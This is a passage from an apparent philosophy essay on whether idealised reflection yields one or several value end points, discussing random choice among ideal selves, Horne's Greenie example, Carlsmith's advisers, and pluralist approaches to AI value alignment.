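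He is right that an answer can be good without being the only good one. A person who can't rank ten excellent restaurants loses nothing by tossing a coin, but only because somebody has already left out the bad ones. Another contributor to the forum imagines an AI that goes through every possible text, discards the nonsense and everything that isn't a constitution, and picks the Constitution of Earth at random from what remains. Few people would look forward to the result, even though every candidate had passed a test.

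So the choice of which end points to include matters far more than the draw. The woman could include only end points she would be content with today, but then she would be selecting them by her present values, which reflection was supposed to improve. If she includes end points she would hate, she may get one. The risk is greater if only a narrow range of futures is worth much, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, because a future that is excellent by the values of one end point might then be nearly worthless by those of another.

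A draw can also be worse than a compromise. If she draws one of the first three outlooks and follows its top-ranked option, she has a one-third chance of giving up meat and a two-thirds chance of eating meat from well-kept animals. According to both the second and third outlooks, eating meat from well-kept animals for certain is better than the draw. When people compete for something they can't share, a lottery can be fair because each of them has a claim to a chance. It is much less clear that the opinions she might come to hold have such claims.

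The random draw has a further problem as a theory of value. If the draw determined what is good for her, drawing again tomorrow could change what is good for her even if nothing about her had changed. The commenter was judging how the future might turn out, and his proposal is more plausible as a way to do that.

### Stopping before the end points separate

Perhaps the trouble comes from asking for a limit at all. Another LessWrong commenter guessed that extrapolation would be fairly stable at first, for example if someone twice as clever as a human thought for ten times as long with ten times as much information, but that with unlimited resources there might be no single result. He compared this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows in its floor. Everyone who walks downhill reaches the valley, but those who keep going settle in different hollows. He would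 therefore stop at a moderately superhuman amount of thought, and use extrapolated volition to choose a direction rather than a final goal.

This could well happen, since Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the opinions of unbiased learners can stay close for an arbitrarily long time before they separate. Carlsmith gives a different reason to prefer modest idealisation. He sometimes imagines a "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is hardly any cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen, because he understands what it is. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its own mind, creating new creatures and building a civilisation. He still wishes the ghosts well, but as they become harder to understand, he loses confidence that their values have much to do with his.

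It is hard to say where to stop without choosing the answer in advance. A rule to stop as soon as different routes give different results can stop too early, because divergence can be temporary. The two people whose odds tripled with each argument would have stopped after one argument and missed their later agreement. A rule to stop when the person could no longer understand her extrapolated self would have stopped Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer too soon.

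The commenter with the valley also suggested that where human values conflict, we could break the tie by favouring whatever increases evolutionary fitness, which at least has a clear definition. But he added that he wouldn't want this to make the population grow fast unless people were spreading into space. He was therefore already judging fitness by the values that the tie-breaker was meant to choose between.

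Stopping early also has a drawback. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues that someone who maximises her present utility function, the numbers that represent how much she values each outcome, does worse than someone who first refines the values behind it. For example, a man who picks the better-paid of two jobs may realise too late that he wanted the money so that he could have free time. The paper treats present values as provisional hypotheses about deeper ones. This is persuasive in the man's case, because he had a deeper aim all along. If people have no settled deeper aim, further reflection may give them one, and then it is harder to say that they would have done worse without it.

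A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes a wager in favour of reflecting for as long as possible, which he thinks suits people who don't yet know what they value. If all reasonable procedures converge, a person gains by reflecting, and if they don't, she loses nothing, since every outcome is as good as any other. He rejects the second half because a somewhat arbitrary procedure might talk someone out of wanting to prevent cruelty, even if she is already sure that she wants to. He seems right about whom the wager suits, but his reasoning lets the most confident people stop first, and a confident racist could use it to avoid reflecting at all.

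### Greenie and her ideal selves

A. Horne (*Synthese*, 2022) lets the actual person choose between her ideal selves. Subjectivists sometimes claim that their theory gives more definite advice than theories of objective value, because a person can compare the strengths of her desires. Horne argues that idealisation makes their advice less definite. It removes some options, such as drinking the petrol, but adds every option the person would want if she knew about it, including fruits she has never tasted and hobbies she has never heard of.

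Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and close relationships, and above all wants to protect the environment. She could live equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology banker. An objectivist about value can accept all four. But Greenie might also find friends, purpose and intellectual challenge as an eco-terrorist, or as the leader of a cult that wants humanity to die out for the planet's sake. An objectivist can exclude these lives because they involve killing people or encouraging them to die, but a subjectivist can't exclude them if the desires fit together.

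Greenie might have a single ideal self who understands all six lives and finds them equally attractive, which wouldn't help her choose. Or it might be impossible for one self to combine them, so that she has several ideal selves who disagree. The conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist, who would despise the conservationist for doing so little.

Horne considers two obvious ways to break the tie. The first is to prefer the ideal self who keeps most of Greenie's present values. But we could count those values by number, by strength or by how long she has held them, and several selves might keep equally many. It also isn't clear why resemblance to her present self should matter, since every ideal self is equally a better-informed version of her.

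Greenie's ideal selves could also vote, but voting may fail in just the cases where she needs it. If the voters are the first, third and fourth outlooks on meat, no meat beats well-kept meat, well-kept meat beats factory-farmed meat, and factory-farmed meat beats no meat, each by two to one. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, produces a tie, with three points for each option. Horne thinks that a cleverer voting method could probably solve such problems, but that Greenie might not care about the result. An option could win for reasons that contradict each other, and she could never work out the count for herself.

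Horne proposes that a person should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, namely the one she would choose if she could see them all. The chosen self acts as a trustee, with authority that she gave it, but it doesn't simply carry out her present wishes. Horne thinks people already do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person they would have to become.

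One worry is that the choice is arbitrary, because we idealised Greenie for her poor judgement and now let that same judgement decide. Horne replies that every candidate is already informed and coherent, so Greenie can't go wrong in the way that the man with the petrol does, and nothing except her is left to settle the matter. She also can't switch between selves whenever she likes. Once she has committed herself to being a biologist, her later ideal selves are idealisations of someone who has made that commitment, and they take account of what she would lose by breaking it.

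This fairly answers the charge that her judgement is too poor to be trusted, but she may still have no determinate choice to make. Horne accepts that the proposal works only if the actual person would respond in a definite way when she surveyed the candidates. Six candidates can appear in 720 orders, and philosophers' verdicts on just two trolley cases depend on which they read first. If Greenie would choose the biologist after meeting the terrorist and the banker after meeting the biologist, the indeterminacy has moved from her ideal selves to her choice between them. Many people may have a clear enough leading candidate, but the proposal was meant for those who are torn.

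Carlsmith also gives the choice to the actual person, but he doesn't think she has to find out what she would choose in some imagined situation. He illustrates the mistake with a man who believes he should do whatever he would do with full information. When the man gets full information and asks what to do, the answer is whatever he would do in exactly this situation. But what he would do is try to do what he should, which returns him to his original question. He could repeat this reasoning forever, because he is trying to conform to a decision nobody has made, so at some point he has to decide.

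On this view idealised selves are advisers, and a person can reject them all. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow him, even if every idealisation procedure led to the same Voldemort. He says this makes subjectivism more like existentialism than its defenders usually admit.

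He grants that he cannot fully explain how such a choice could be more than arbitrary, but he distinguishes it from picking one of two identical haystacks, since a person who has chosen what to value is no longer indifferent. A commenter on his essay asked why the choice needed to be non-arbitrary at all, and said that calling it infallible was as odd as calling someone's taste in food infallible. That may be a subjectivist's best answer about careers and hobbies. It is harder to accept when Greenie picks the terrorist, because her choice then affects other people.

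### Compromise without a shared end point

Since people have to live with each other's choices, some researchers would stop looking for a shared end point and ask how people who disagree can get along. Most recent papers on AI and human values that reject extrapolated volition take some form of this view.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, find humanity's extrapolated volition not very useful as an idea. They think it suggests that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject. In their view, societies work despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because courts, legislatures and shared customs keep conflicts under control. They follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who denied that each culture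 builds its morality on a common human core. On this view, people have the detailed morality of their own culture and feel its local rules as strongly as the ones everybody shares.

Their criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who didn't assume that people's wishes would cohere. But he said little about how people should settle the questions his machine would leave alone, and this is what Leibo and colleagues want to study.

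*Societal and technological progress* (2025) rejects what it calls the "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values. The paper compares this axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. It then develops an approach to AI safety that does not assume convergence, even on factual questions. The comparison shows that one can do without the axiom, but it is not evidence about whether people would converge.

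Other papers object to how the field describes values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers and criticises the assumption that values are individual, static and reducible to a single quantity that people maximise. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish without imposing one idea of a good life. Users and communities would decide what the systems aim at, and many legitimate centres would share oversight.

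In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) would require every AI system to be accurate, competent, honest and lawful, whatever anyone wants, and let it adapt to different values within those limits. They object that extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down", since what people would want is still the test of what is correct. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, a machine that followed its wishes would deceive people. Kazeev and Phan accept that their choice of requirements comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each requirement has an external check. For example, we can compare a system's factual claims with the facts.

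An external check can show whether a system is honest, but it can't show that honesty should override what people would want after reflection. Kazeev and Phan defend their minimum mainly as a set of means needed for almost any goal. This argument is strong for accuracy but weaker for honesty in the case they worry about, where a lie would serve the goal better.

The parties to a compromise may also disagree about how to reach it. They have to settle who takes part, what happens if they fail to agree, and whether a majority can overrule the rest. If they bargain, those with more power will probably get more of what they want, and some of those affected can't bargain at all. People with the four outlooks on meat might agree to farm some chickens well and others cheaply, but the chickens would have had no say. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with custom, since slavery was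 once considered appropriate in societies that practised it. To criticise such an arrangement, we need a view of what is right that doesn't depend on what people have agreed on.

People with different values can therefore use compromise to decide how to share a country or an AI system. But the woman can't use it to find out whether eating meat is wrong, which is the kind of question idealising subjectivists wanted to answer.

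### What becomes of moral facts

A subjectivist who accepts that there are several end points can describe the result in three ways. An example is the claim that eating meat from well-kept animals is better than eating none, assuming the first three outlooks are the admissible ones.

A relativist says that the claim is true relative to the second and third outlooks and false relative to the first. Railton can accept much of the familiar relativism about different people, but relativism within one person is much harder to accept. If the woman asks what is good for her, it doesn't help to hear that the answer depends on which of her possible selves she means. Firth could accept neither kind, since he wanted one standard for everybody.

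One could treat a claim on which the admissible end points disagree as vague, like "he is bald" said of a man with thinning hair. A claim is then true if every admissible end point accepts it, false if every one rejects it, and otherwise neither. So it is true that meat from well-kept animals is better than factory-farmed meat, but neither true nor false that it is better than no meat. Oddly, "either meat from well-kept animals is better than no meat, or no meat is better" is true, because every admissible end point accepts one half or the other, although neither half is true by itself.

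Describing morality as vague at the edges keeps ordinary moral talk mostly intact, and it suits cases where the end points agree about nearly everything. But people turn to moral theories for help with questions like whether to eat meat, which they can't leave open as easily as whether a man is bald. If most of the questions people argue about were unsettled, it would be misleading to say that morality was vague only at the edges.

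The third description is that there is no moral fact on contested questions. On this view, when two well-informed people disagree about eating meat from well-kept animals, neither is mistaken, and each is trying to win the other over to a way of living. A subjectivist can hold that there is no fact about the best kind of farm, but that torturing someone for fun is wrong because every admissible end point condemns it. She would still have to defend her list of admissible end points, because if it included even one coherent sadist's end point, there would be no moral fact about torture either.

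A moral realist can avoid all three, because on her view the existence of several end points shows only that reflection is an unreliable guide to the moral truth.

People who don't believe in independent moral facts might wonder why they should work on their values at all, when they could follow their intuitions case by case. Carlsmith takes this question seriously and is dissatisfied with two common answers, that one simply likes being consistent and that inconsistent people can lose money through a series of trades. The question is harder for someone with several possible end points. If the woman made her views about animals fully systematic, she might become a vegetarian or be content to buy meat from a good butcher, and she has no reason yet to prefer either result. She can still find out how the chickens she buys were raised before she buys more.
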